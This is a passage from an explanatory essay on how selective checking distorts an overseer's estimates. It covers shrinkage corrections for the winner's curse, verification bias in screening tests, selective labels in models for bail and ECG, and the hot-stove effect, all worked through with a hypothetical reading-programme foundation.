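An overseer that can't afford a new measurement can discount the claims it has. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The overseer starts from what it believes about proposals in general and moves towards the claim only as far as the claim's reliability justifies. With bell curves, the rule is

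expected true gain = m + α × (claim − m)

where m is the average true gain of all proposals, and α is the variance of the true gains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the foundation's example m is 0 and α is 1/2, so the foundation should halve every claim. If it also has a noisy check result for a winner, it should add the result to the claim and divide by three. For the 113 programmes that passed both bars, this gives the correct average of 1.33.

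m and α are hard to know. If the foundation thought that the standard deviation of true gains was 2 instead of 1, it would set α at 0.8 and expect 1.47 from its winners instead of 0.92. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people who know little about the true values tend to assume they are more spread out than they are, so some overstatement remains after the correction.

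Getting m wrong can do as much damage. A default that people have refined for years may be much better than the average proposal. If the average true gain were −1, with everything else unchanged, the winners would claim 1.64 on average and deliver 0.32, while halving their claims would give an estimate of 0.82. A claim of 1 would have an expected true gain of zero, so the foundation would need a bar of at least 1 to avoid funding programmes that made things worse on average. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, similarly concluded that if valuations are noisy and the status quo is better than a random innovation, company managers should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better. The more successful the company already is, the higher its bar should be. A high bar can therefore be a sensible response to inflated claims, although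 it doesn't make the winning claims more accurate.

The foundation can learn the right discount from its own checks. If it compares results with claims, it will find that winners who claimed 1.2 deliver 0.6 on average and those who claimed 2 deliver 1. The bar doesn't distort this comparison, because the foundation selected winners by their claims alone. It can then apply the discount to future claims above the bar before checking them, but applying it to claims below the bar would be extrapolation.

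Technology companies face the problem on a large scale. They run thousands of A/B tests, which compare users randomly shown a new version of a product with a control group, and they launch the versions that seem to do well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) develops a correction for tests at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same α for all equally precise tests, which works well if true effects follow a bell curve but reduces the occasional very large effect too much. The hybrid method reduces extreme results proportionally less. For a claim of 3 in the foundation's example, ordinary shrinkage gives 1.5 and the hybrid gives 2.14. The lower figure is correct there because the example assumes a bell curve. The hybrid is meant for cases where the true gains may have more extreme values than a bell curve would allow.

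To see how this worked in practice, the researchers used 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time on new samples. They measured how far each method's estimate was from the result of the repeat test:

| Estimate | Average error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Original result, uncorrected | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

The hybrid method reduced the error by about 21% and ordinary shrinkage by 12%. The repeat tests had errors of their own, so even a perfect estimate would have shown some error. In these tests, the corrections improved the estimates but barely changed the reliability of the intervals. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that intervals meant to contain the repeat result 90% of the time did so 92% of the time without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage.

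Mudd and colleagues also explain that shrinkage with a well-chosen prior needs no further adjustment for selection when a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that pass. It does need further adjustment when the company tests a single change several times and uses only the tests that the change passed. A foundation would need the same adjustment if it repeated its checks on a promising programme and filed only the favourable results.

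### Which correction to use

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections for two kinds of experiment. In a "champion-challenger" experiment, a company has a default and tests whether a new version is better by enough to justify switching. In a "pick-the-best" experiment, there is no default, and the company looks for the best of several versions. The researchers point out that when the champion is already highly optimised, most challengers will probably bring no improvement.

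They distinguish two meanings of the winner's curse. The selective curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value. The global curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option, which may be a different one. Regret is how much the decision-maker loses by not having chosen the best option. The three are related by an identity:

selective curse − global curse = regret

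Suppose programme A has a true gain of 1.0 and an estimated gain of 2.0, while programme B has a true gain of 1.4 and an estimated gain of 1.1. The foundation picks A. The selective curse is 1.0, the global curse is 0.6, and the regret is 0.4. A method can therefore reduce one kind of curse without improving the choice.

Berman and colleagues associate the global curse with champion-challenger experiments. But a foundation that wants to know whether a switch will be worthwhile probably cares more about the selective curse, because it will get the programme it chose, which may not be the best one available.

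They tested the corrections in simulated experiments with two versions and between 20 and 100 participants, repeating each set-up 20,000 times. In cross-fitting, the analyst picks the winner with one half of the data and estimates its value with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In a bootstrap correction, the analyst draws many new samples from the existing data, sees how much the winner's value is overstated in them, and subtracts that amount. The best method depended on the size of the true difference, which they measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes:

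| True difference | To reduce the selective curse | To reduce the global curse | To reduce regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

When one version is much better than the other, it nearly always wins without needing much luck, so correcting the estimates mainly adds noise. Leaving them uncorrected is also the best way to reduce regret, because the analyst can then use all the data to pick the winner.

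The right method depends on the true difference, which an overseer doesn't know in advance. If its default is hard to beat, it should expect small differences, for which cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of what the winner will deliver. But Berman and colleagues warn that corrections usually make estimates more variable. In a champion-challenger experiment, the company may then be unable to tell whether the winner beats the default, and may keep the default when switching would have been better.

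### When inflated claims lead to bad decisions

The usual reply to the objection is that the choice can be right even when the estimate is wrong. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says the "curse" is that a naive estimate of the value will be too optimistic, not that the optimizer makes bad decisions. He is right in the foundation's original example. Halving every claim leaves the applicants in the same order, and a bar of 1 for the claims becomes a bar of 0.5 for the expected gains, so the same 240 applicants win.

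The reply fails when some claims are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant claims 2.0 from a small pilot, with an error standard deviation of 2, and another claims 0.9 from a large trial, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The foundation checks the first and rejects the second. But the right α is 0.2 for the pilot and 0.8 for the trial, so the expected true gains are 0.40 and 0.72. An exact check adds more value for the pilot, because the foundation can refuse the programme if it turns out to be worse than the default. Even so, a check followed by a decision would be worth 0.59 on average for the pilot and 0.73 for the trial, before subtracting the cost of the check.

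To treat applicants fairly, the foundation needs different bars for different levels of precision. An ordinary applicant who just clears the bar of 1 has an expected gain of 0.5. To reach the same expected gain, the applicant with the pilot would have to claim 2.5, and the one with the trial only about 0.63. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by discounted estimates is on average at least as good as choosing by the original ones, if the prior is right.

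The size of a gain also matters because switching costs money. Suppose retraining teachers and buying new books costs the equivalent of 0.7 units. A programme with a claim of 1.2 seems to leave a profit of 0.5, but its expected true gain is 0.6, so switching would lose 0.1 on average. A foundation that relied on unchecked claims would make this mistake for every winner with a claim between 1 and 1.4, which is about a third of them. A foundation with exact checks would avoid the mistake by comparing the cost with the true gain.

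People don't seem to make the necessary allowance on their own. In *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova report four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. In one experiment, described in the Tuck School of Business's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2018), participants looked at listings for recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated it significantly compared with their estimates for houses assigned at random. In another experiment, participants overestimated the houses they later chose even before choosing them, so a wish to justify the choice can't be the whole explanation. The overoptimism was worse when there were more options, when the options were close in value, and when people were less certain about them.

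Feiler advises picking the option that looks best and then lowering one's expectations. In his example, a manager estimates demand for five possible products and chooses the one with the highest estimate, 58,000 units. That choice is sensible, but she then plans production, financing and marketing for 58,000 customers, and fewer will probably buy it.

The error becomes more serious when an overseer adds up many winning claims to set a budget. If the foundation funded all 240 winners, their claimed gains would total about 440 units and their true gains 220. At a hundred children per unit, it would plan for 44,000 additional readers and get 22,000. Funding more programmes doesn't help, because winners' errors don't cancel out. Mudd and colleagues note that companies use such totals, for example each business unit's total over a year, to decide where to invest. A business unit that ran many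 small, noisy tests could look more productive than one that achieved the same gains with a few careful tests.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure made between 2000 and 2014, whose costs overran by a total of $2.77 billion. They estimate that only about 24% of the overrun came from a general tendency to underestimate costs, and the rest from selecting options whose costs had been underestimated by chance. The split depends on their statistical model, since nobody knows what the rejected options would have cost. If it is roughly right, penalties for optimistic forecasts would have prevented only a small part of the overrun, and the authorities would have needed to budget for more than the winning estimates even if every forecaster had been honest.

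## The objection that errors among the rejected cannot be seen

An overseer can correct winners' inflated claims by checking the winners, but those checks don't help it find the good proposals it turned down. In the foundation's example, 88% of the programmes that clear the bar beat the default, and the foundation can calculate this figure from its files. It can't calculate from them that it rejects 58% of all the programmes that would have beaten the default, or that 38% of the programmes it rejects are better than what it already funds.

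### Half of a two-by-two table

The 1,000 proposals fall into four groups:

| | Beats the default | Doesn't beat it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim above the bar, checked | 211 | 29 | 240 |
| Claim below the bar, unchecked | 289 | 471 | 760 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The foundation knows every number in the first row but only the total of the second. It can therefore calculate the 88% (211 out of 240), but not the 58% (289 out of 500) or the 38% (289 out of 760), because it never observes the 289.

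All three percentages depend only on p, the probability that a claim clears the bar, which is about 0.24. An applicant's claim is the error plus the true gain. Let D be the error minus the true gain. Because the error and the true gain are independent and follow bell curves with equal variances, D has the same distribution as the claim and is independent of it. D is larger than the claim exactly when the true gain is negative.

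A winner is therefore worse than the default when its claim exceeds 1 and its D is larger still. The claim and D both exceed 1 with probability p², and each is equally likely to be the larger, so bad winners make up p²/2 of all proposals. Good winners make up the rest of the p, or p − p²/2. Half of all proposals are good, which leaves ½ − p + p²/2 = (1 − p)²/2 for the missed improvements. Dividing by the right totals gives

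share of winners that beat the default = 1 − p/2 = 88%

share of good proposals that the overseer rejects = (1 − p)² = 58%

share of the rejected pile that beats the default = (1 − p)/2 = 38%

If the foundation raised its bar to 2, p would fall to about 0.08. The share of winners that beat the default would rise to 96%, but the foundation would miss 85% of the good proposals. An overseer that judges itself by its winners would see the rise but not the missed proposals.

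These formulas hold for one particular population, and the foundation can't tell from its files whether its applicants come from that population. Above the bar, the expected true gain is half the claim, so it falls by 0.5 for each unit the claim falls. Suppose a second population has the same distribution of claims and the same relationship above the bar, but below the bar the expected true gain falls by 1.5 per unit, with the same scatter around it. An applicant who claims 0 then has an expected true gain of −1 instead of 0.

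| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that clear the bar | 240 | 240 |
| Winners that beat the default | 211 | 211 |
| Missed improvements | 289 | 100 |
| Share of good proposals missed | 58% | 32% |
| Share of the rejected pile that beats the default | 38% | 13% |

The two populations would produce the same claims and the same check results, so no statistical test on the foundation's files could distinguish them.

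### How bad it could be

The foundation can still work out the best and worst cases. If m is the number of missed improvements per 1,000 proposals, then

missed share = m / (211 + m)

Without further assumptions, m can be anything from 0 to 760, so the missed share lies between 0 and 760/971, or 78%. With a bar of 2, the upper limit would be 92%. Further years of records would make the estimates of the 211 and the 760 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. The range also covers only the share of proposals missed, not how much better than the default a missed programme could be.

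Programmes with lower claims are plausibly no more likely to beat the default than those with higher claims. Programmes that only just clear the bar beat the default 76% of the time, so under this assumption at most 76% of rejected programmes would beat it. That lowers the upper limit only from 78% to 73%.

The foundation would learn far more from a single outside number. If it knew that half of all proposals, or 500, beat the default, it could subtract its 211 good winners and find that it had rejected 289 good proposals. The bar hides only one independent number in the table, but the foundation can't get that number by following the rule.

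### Verification bias

Doctors have long used a bar of this kind. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) gives a rough indication of prostate cancer, and a biopsy gives a much firmer one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Little is therefore known about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias.

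They also distinguish the figures it biases from those it doesn't. A test's positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, which corresponds to the foundation's 88%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, so the foundation's missed share corresponds to 1 minus sensitivity. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values remain unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, the predictive values are biased too.

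Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of diseased people among those whom doctors did examine and applies it to everybody with the same test result. In the foundation's terms, let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of proposals above and below the bar, and let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of good proposals among those checked in each group. Then

missed share = n₀q₀ / (n₁q₁ + n₀q₀)

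Cronin and Vickers illustrate the correction with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan misses 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. The correction gives an estimate of 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers among all the patients with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among all those with normal scans. By these estimates, the scan misses 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%.

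The correction assumes that the decision to biopsy a patient depends only on recorded information, which here is the scan result. If the 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy because they felt ill, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make 43% too high.

An overseer that follows the rule strictly meets this assumption, since the claim alone determines who gets a check. But it never checks anyone below the bar, so q₀ is zero divided by zero and the formula is undefined. Setting q₀ to zero would make the missed share zero whatever the rejected pile contained. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle in studies that examine only patients with a positive test. Some cells of the results table are then "structural zeros", empty because of the study's design,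 and standard models can't estimate what belongs in them without extra constraints.

The formula can produce an estimate from a handful of checks below the bar, but that estimate is unreliable. In the scan example, finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 biopsies would reduce the estimated share of missed cancers from 43% to 23%, and finding 1 would reduce it to 13%. Cronin and Vickers also looked at a real study of a test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

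They then simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive examination, mostly those with high test results. The corrected estimates of the test's accuracy were right on average, but they varied as much as estimates from a study of 100 people who had all been examined, so the thousands of unchecked cases did not make up for the small number of checked ones.

Screening programmes still report estimates that depend on people they never tested. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) reviewed software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in *Beyond overall accuracy*. Programmes send people with high scores for a laboratory test. In a large project in the Philippines, a higher threshold raised the estimated share of laboratory tests avoided from 25% to 42% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. The reviewers call these figures "pseudo-estimates",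 because most people with low scores never had the laboratory test. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysis handled people without a definite result.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave selective labels their name in machine learning in a 2017 paper about decisions such as bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether the defendant would return for trial. They also considered a difficulty that a strict bar doesn't have, which is that judges see things that aren't recorded in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and these may affect both the decision and the outcome.

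Real overseers often use their judgment to decide what to check, rather than a strict cutoff. Suppose a foundation has 100 proposals with a claim of 0.8 and checks 20 of them because the applicants made a good impression at a meeting. Of these 20, 16 beat the default, but only 40 of the other 80 do. The files contain the claims but not the impressions, so a statistician who applied the Begg and Greenes correction would assume that 80% of the unchecked proposals also beat the default, and would estimate 64 missed improvements instead of 40. If the foundation had checked the applicants it was suspicious of, the estimate would have been too low.

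*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations of the models that make them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only bounds, not an exact answer, when the decision-maker sees more than the data contain. For an exact answer, it requires that selection depend only on recorded information and that cases of every kind have a real chance of selection. A strict bar fails the second condition, called overlap, because it gives a claim of 0.8 no chance of being checked.

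*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) considers failures of overlap even when the data contain every relevant reason. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants has no cases like theirs, so it can only extrapolate. The paper suggests treating experts' consistent verdicts as correct, so that if nearly all experts would reject a certain kind of case, the model learns that such cases are bad.

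Treating a verdict as correct can be sensible when many knowledgeable people have reached it independently. A bar also gives consistent verdicts, but only because it applies the same rule every time. If the foundation treated its bar's verdicts as correct, it would record all 760 rejected proposals as failures and conclude that it had missed no good ones.

An overseer can make a similar mistake by measuring its errors only on the cases it accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders that want creditworthy people from two groups to have the same chance of a loan. If a lender calculates this chance only among people it accepted, the gap between the groups is always zero, because everyone counted got a loan. Similarly, a foundation that looked for missed improvements among its checked proposals would never find any, wherever it set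 the bar.

If some decision-makers are more lenient than others, their results give some information about the cases that stricter ones reject. Suppose the foundation assigns proposals at random to two officers, one with a bar of 1 and the other with a bar of 0. Per 1,000 proposals, the lenient officer finds 375 that beat the default. Nobody checks the 500 with claims below zero, so the total that beat the default is between 375 and 875. The strict officer finds only 211 of these, and so misses between 44% and 76% of them. With the strict officer's results alone, the limits were 0 and 78%.

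Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, develop this idea for cases where the decision-makers' reasons were not all recorded. They prove that differences between decision-makers can give an exact answer under an assumption they consider too strong for most purposes, so they also derive bounds. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* explains the approach by imagining a judge who releases nearly all defendants. If the court assigned cases to this judge at random, the outcomes would show how defendants in general behave. A foundation that applies one bar to everyone has no equivalent of this judge.

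### Models that got the rejected cases backwards

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) shows what can happen when people apply a pattern from checked cases to unchecked ones. It examined AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models were meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm the syndrome by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart and look at its arteries. They do this only for patients they are already worried about.

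The researchers used records from the emergency department of an American teaching hospital. They further trained three existing ECG models on 2,437 visits by patients who had a catheterisation within ten days. The models learned to predict whether doctors would then open or bypass a blocked artery. The researchers also applied them to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody had looked at these patients' arteries, so the researchers compared the models' scores with deaths and other serious heart problems over the next 30 days.

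They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The three models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among the patients who had a catheterisation. Among the untested patients, their AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing, so the patients they rated as safer tended to be more likely to have the outcome.

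Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to a combination of selective testing and cases that ECGs can't detect. Unstable angina, one form of the syndrome, may leave the ECG looking normal. A patient with a normal ECG usually has a catheterisation only because something else worries the doctor, such as severe chest pain. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. The model learns this association as if it reflected how hearts work, when it results from how doctors choose patients for testing.

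To test this explanation, the researchers trained more models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where all the patients in the data had had their arteries examined. Each model learned to recognise a different form of the syndrome. The table shows how well the models predicted serious heart problems among the untested American patients.

| What the model learned to recognise | AUC among untested patients |
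|---|---|
| Heart attack with a completely blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| All forms of the syndrome together | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores for unstable angina, 34.3% had serious heart problems within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

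The comparison between tested and untested patients isn't exact, because the researchers had to use different outcomes for the two groups, and serious heart problems can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. The Chongqing comparison is stronger evidence for their explanation. All five models were evaluated on the same patients and the same outcome, and only the model for the condition hardest to see on an ECG performed badly.

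A simulation also suggested that the usual statistical correction, which gives extra weight to tested cases that resemble the untested ones, wouldn't have helped. Weights calculated from the information available to the model left the AUC at 0.378. Weights calculated from the true probabilities of testing raised it to 0.638, but those probabilities also depended on information hidden from the model, and a real analyst wouldn't know them.

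A foundation that selects strictly by claims wouldn't run into this reversal, because it treats all applicants with the same claim alike. But a foundation could run into it by making exceptions, such as checking modest claims only when an officer had heard good things about the applicant. The modest claims in its files would then look more promising than modest claims usually are, and the foundation might lower its bar for everyone and end up checking weak proposals.

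### Extending the winners' pattern below the bar

Defenders of the rule can reply that the foundation can estimate the errors among the rejected proposals without paying to check them. It has both a claim and a check result for each of the 240 winners, and in the first population their expected true gain is half the claim, with a scatter of about 0.71 around it. If the same pattern holds below the bar, the foundation can calculate each rejected proposal's chance of beating the default from its claim. The chance is 71% for a claim of 0.8, 50% for a claim of 0, and 24% for a claim of −1. Adding up these chances for all 760 rejected proposals gives 289, which is correct.

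In the second population, the same calculation still gives 289, but the correct number is 100. The foundation would believe that 38% of its rejected proposals were better than the default when only 13% were. Valdrighi and colleagues derive that the resulting error for the whole population is the rejection rate times the average error on the rejected cases. Here that is 0.76 × 25 percentage points, so the foundation would overestimate the share of good proposals among all applicants by 19 points.

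Applicants respond to the bar the foundation chose, so the second population is less contrived than the defenders might claim. Its pattern changes exactly at the bar, which would be an odd coincidence in nature but has a plausible cause here. Applicants who expect to clear the bar know that somebody will check their figures, so they have a reason to prepare them carefully. Those who expect to fall short have much less reason, since nobody will check theirs. A claim of 0.8 may then be a poorer guide to the truth than a claim of 1.2, and the line fitted to the winners wouldn't show it.

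Extending the fitted line is more convincing close to the bar than far from it. Only 122 of the 760 rejected claims lie between 0.5 and 1, and these account for 85 of the 289 missed improvements. Another 125 missed improvements come from claims below zero, which are more than one unit from the nearest check. Most of these proposals would probably never arrive in practice, because few real applicants would admit to being worse than the default. Even if the straight line is right, 240 checks don't determine it exactly. The average true gain of the rejected claims is −0.29, and the estimate from the fitted line would have a margin of error of about ±0.33.

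Economists have long used models that generalize from selected cases to everyone else, most famously one that James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It allows cases to be selected for unrecorded reasons but assumes that those reasons follow a bell curve. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, show that Heckman's model is a special case of a broader family. They point out that without further constraints, only the model's assumed mathematical form supports any conclusion about untested patients, and only weakly. In their words, these patients "could all have the disease or never have the disease".

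Their own work shows that an extension can succeed with outside information. They studied 54,746 British women under 45. About half had a mammogram over the following ten years, and about 3% of those women received a breast cancer diagnosis. In their model, the researchers fixed the share of all the women who would develop breast cancer at about 2%, a figure from national statistics. They also assumed that some characteristics, such as height, affect who gets a mammogram only through the risk of cancer.

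Some of the women without a mammogram came back for a later visit, so the researchers could partly test the predictions. Of those in the model's highest-risk fifth, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% in the lowest-risk fifth. Without the national figure, the model's estimated risk of breast cancer first rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical research. Younger women rarely have mammograms, and those who have them tend to be at unusually high risk, so the estimated pattern reflected testing policy rather than biology.

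The foundation has no equivalent of either source of help. No registry records what share of reading programmes would beat the current one. A programme that nobody funds teaches no children, so it leaves no results to compare with its claim, whereas cancer may eventually become apparent in a woman who never had a mammogram. The foundation has to rely on the line fitted to its winners, and it can't tell from its records whether that line is wrong below the bar.

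## The objection that the overseer learns the wrong things about proposers

An overseer that hears from the same proposers every year will start to judge them by their past claims. The foundation might stop investigating an applicant whose figures have failed twice, or give less weight to the next claim from someone whose last one fell short. The basic rule treats equal claims alike, but a real overseer can hardly avoid considering a proposer's record. That record contains results only for the claims the overseer checked, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones, and honest proposers can look like exaggerators.

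### Why a bad start lasts

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the first problem the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The effect doesn't require prejudice or bad arithmetic. Somebody tries an option and forms an estimate of it, which by chance is too high or too low. If it is too high, they try the option again, and the new results pull the estimate down. If it is too low, they avoid the option and so get no new results that could correct the estimate.

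Denrell and March wanted to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. They showed that anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against risky and novel options, even if they don't dislike risk or change. An option with variable results is more likely to start badly, and they tend not to try an option again after a bad start.

Suppose the foundation keeps a record of how reliable each proposer is, where reliability means the chance that a check confirms the proposer's claim. At first it considers every reliability between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' rule then gives

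estimated reliability = (confirmed claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2)

The estimate starts at 1/2. The foundation permanently stops checking a proposer once the estimate falls below 0.3. One failed check lowers it to 1/3, so the foundation keeps checking. A second failure lowers it to 1/4, and the foundation stops.

A proposer who is right 60% of the time fails both of its first two checks with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Some others get past these checks but fall below 0.3 later, for example after one confirmed claim and four failures. In total, the foundation eventually shuts out about 20% of these fairly reliable proposers.

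By contrast, the foundation corrects its estimate of a proposer it overrates, because it keeps checking that proposer's claims. A proposer who is right only 20% of the time may be right on the first check, which raises the estimate to 2/3, but failures then accumulate and the foundation eventually shuts out every such proposer. Of the proposers who are right 60% of the time, about 80% end up with an estimate close to 0.6 and the rest stay below 0.3. None stays at 0.9 to offset the low estimates, so the average is 0.53.

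An overseer that checks less after a bad start has the same problem in a milder form. In the main example of *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner twice tries an option whose results are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results are positive on average, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Ten new results dilute a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new result dilutes a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The learner's final estimate therefore averages −0.141 over all possible starts, instead of 0, and it is negative 58.7% of the time.

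Denrell proves that the average is too low for any distribution of results, as long as the learner always takes at least one more sample and takes more when the first ones were better. If the distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, most learners underestimate the true value. Giving extra weight to recent results doesn't remove the bias, but taking many more samples does. The bias reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start, so an overseer that concentrated its checks on proposers with poor records would tend to overrate them.

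A Bayesian learner allows for the fact that some estimates rest on fewer results. Its beliefs are correct on average over all the options it might face, whatever rule it uses for further sampling, because its current belief already includes everything it can expect to learn. But if results and true values both follow bell curves, and a better first impression leads to more samples, most such learners still end up pessimistic, with final beliefs below the average of the prior. With the same choice between ten further samples and one, the share is 53.4% when the variance of results around the true value equals the variance of the true values, and 57.7% when it is five times as large. The average is still correct because the high beliefs rest on more samples and so can move further from the prior average than the low ones.

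### Honest proposers who look like exaggerators

The second distortion arises even if the foundation chooses whom to check by their claims and ignores their reputations. Because of the satisficer's curse, the checked claims in the running example exceed the true values by 0.92 on average, even though nobody exaggerates.

A foundation that doesn't know about the curse will probably conclude that its applicants exaggerate. The obvious remedy is to subtract the observed shortfall from every later claim and keep the bar at 1. An applicant now has to claim more than 1.92. The next year's checks show an even larger shortfall, because a claim needs more luck to clear a higher bar, so the foundation subtracts more:

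| Year | Claim needed | Claims that clear it | Average shortfall found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 24% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 8.8% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 5.3% | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 4.2% | 1.51 |
| Eventually | 2.56 | 3.5% | 1.56 |

Each year's checks seem to confirm that the foundation was right to be suspicious and should have been more so. The required claim settles at 2.56, the bar of 1 plus a shortfall of 1.56. By then the foundation misses 93% of the programmes that would have beaten the default, up from 58%.

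The foundation also spends less on checks, so its net loss is smaller than the fall in true gain. Being able to check a claim of exactly 1, and refuse the programme if it turns out worse than the default, is worth about 0.6 units to the foundation. A bar of 1 is therefore right when a check costs 0.6. At that price, 1,000 proposals at first bring the foundation 230 units of true gain for 144 units spent on checks, a net gain of 86. Eventually they bring 55 units for 21 spent on checks, a net gain of 34.

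*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) analyses a related trap in a different problem, deciding when to stop searching. People's decisions determine which outcomes they see, and they misunderstand how the outcomes are related. When they settle for less and stop sooner, they see fewer outcomes and draw more pessimistic conclusions. People with the right model learn the truth in the long run, even though their decisions also limit what they see.

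The right model for the foundation is the discount for noise described earlier. If the foundation halves every claim, its winners deliver what it expects wherever it sets the bar, so it has no shortfall to explain and no reason to raise the bar.

The discount also helps the foundation compare individual applicants. The next table adds some who raise or lower all their claims by 1, and some whose claims are unusually precise or noisy. The foundation halves most claims, but multiplies the precise ones, which come from large trials, by 0.8 and the noisy ones, which come from small pilots, by 0.2. The last column shows how far the results fall short of the discounted claims.

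| Applicant | Claims that clear the bar of 1 | Average shortfall | Shortfall after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates by 1 | 8% | 0.32 | −0.50 |
| Honest, large trials (error 0.5) | 19% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Honest, ordinary evidence (error 1) | 24% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Exaggerates by 1 | 50% | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| Honest, small pilots (error 2) | 33% | 1.97 | 0 |

The raw shortfall makes an honest applicant with small pilots look worse than one who exaggerates. It even makes the applicant who understates everything seem to overclaim slightly. After discounting, all three honest applicants have a shortfall of zero, and only the two who shade their claims do not.

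This works on average, but the foundation would need many checks to be confident about any one applicant. True gains scatter around the discounted claim with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a gap of 0.5 reaches two standard errors only after eight checks. An honest applicant with ordinary evidence who submits one proposal a year would need about 33 years to collect eight checks. One who understates by 1 would need a century, so the overseer learns least about the proposers who understate most.

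The foundation also has to know how noisy each applicant's evidence is. If it treated the small pilots as ordinary evidence and halved those claims, it would find a shortfall of 0.74 and again suspect an honest applicant.

### People who see outcomes only for what they accept

Psychologists have tested how people learn in this position. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used a computer game called BeanFest. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and players saw one at a time and chose whether to eat it. Eating a good bean raised a player's energy by 10 points, and eating a bad one lowered it by 10. Players learned nothing about a bean they didn't eat.

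In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. During the game, they learned to avoid the bad beans but didn't start eating more of the good ones.

One possible explanation is that people pay more attention to losses. The second experiment, with 208 students, tested this by showing about half the players what each bean they rejected would have done. The difference between good and bad beans disappeared for these players and remained large for the others. It made no difference whether the instructions told players to win points or to avoid losing them.

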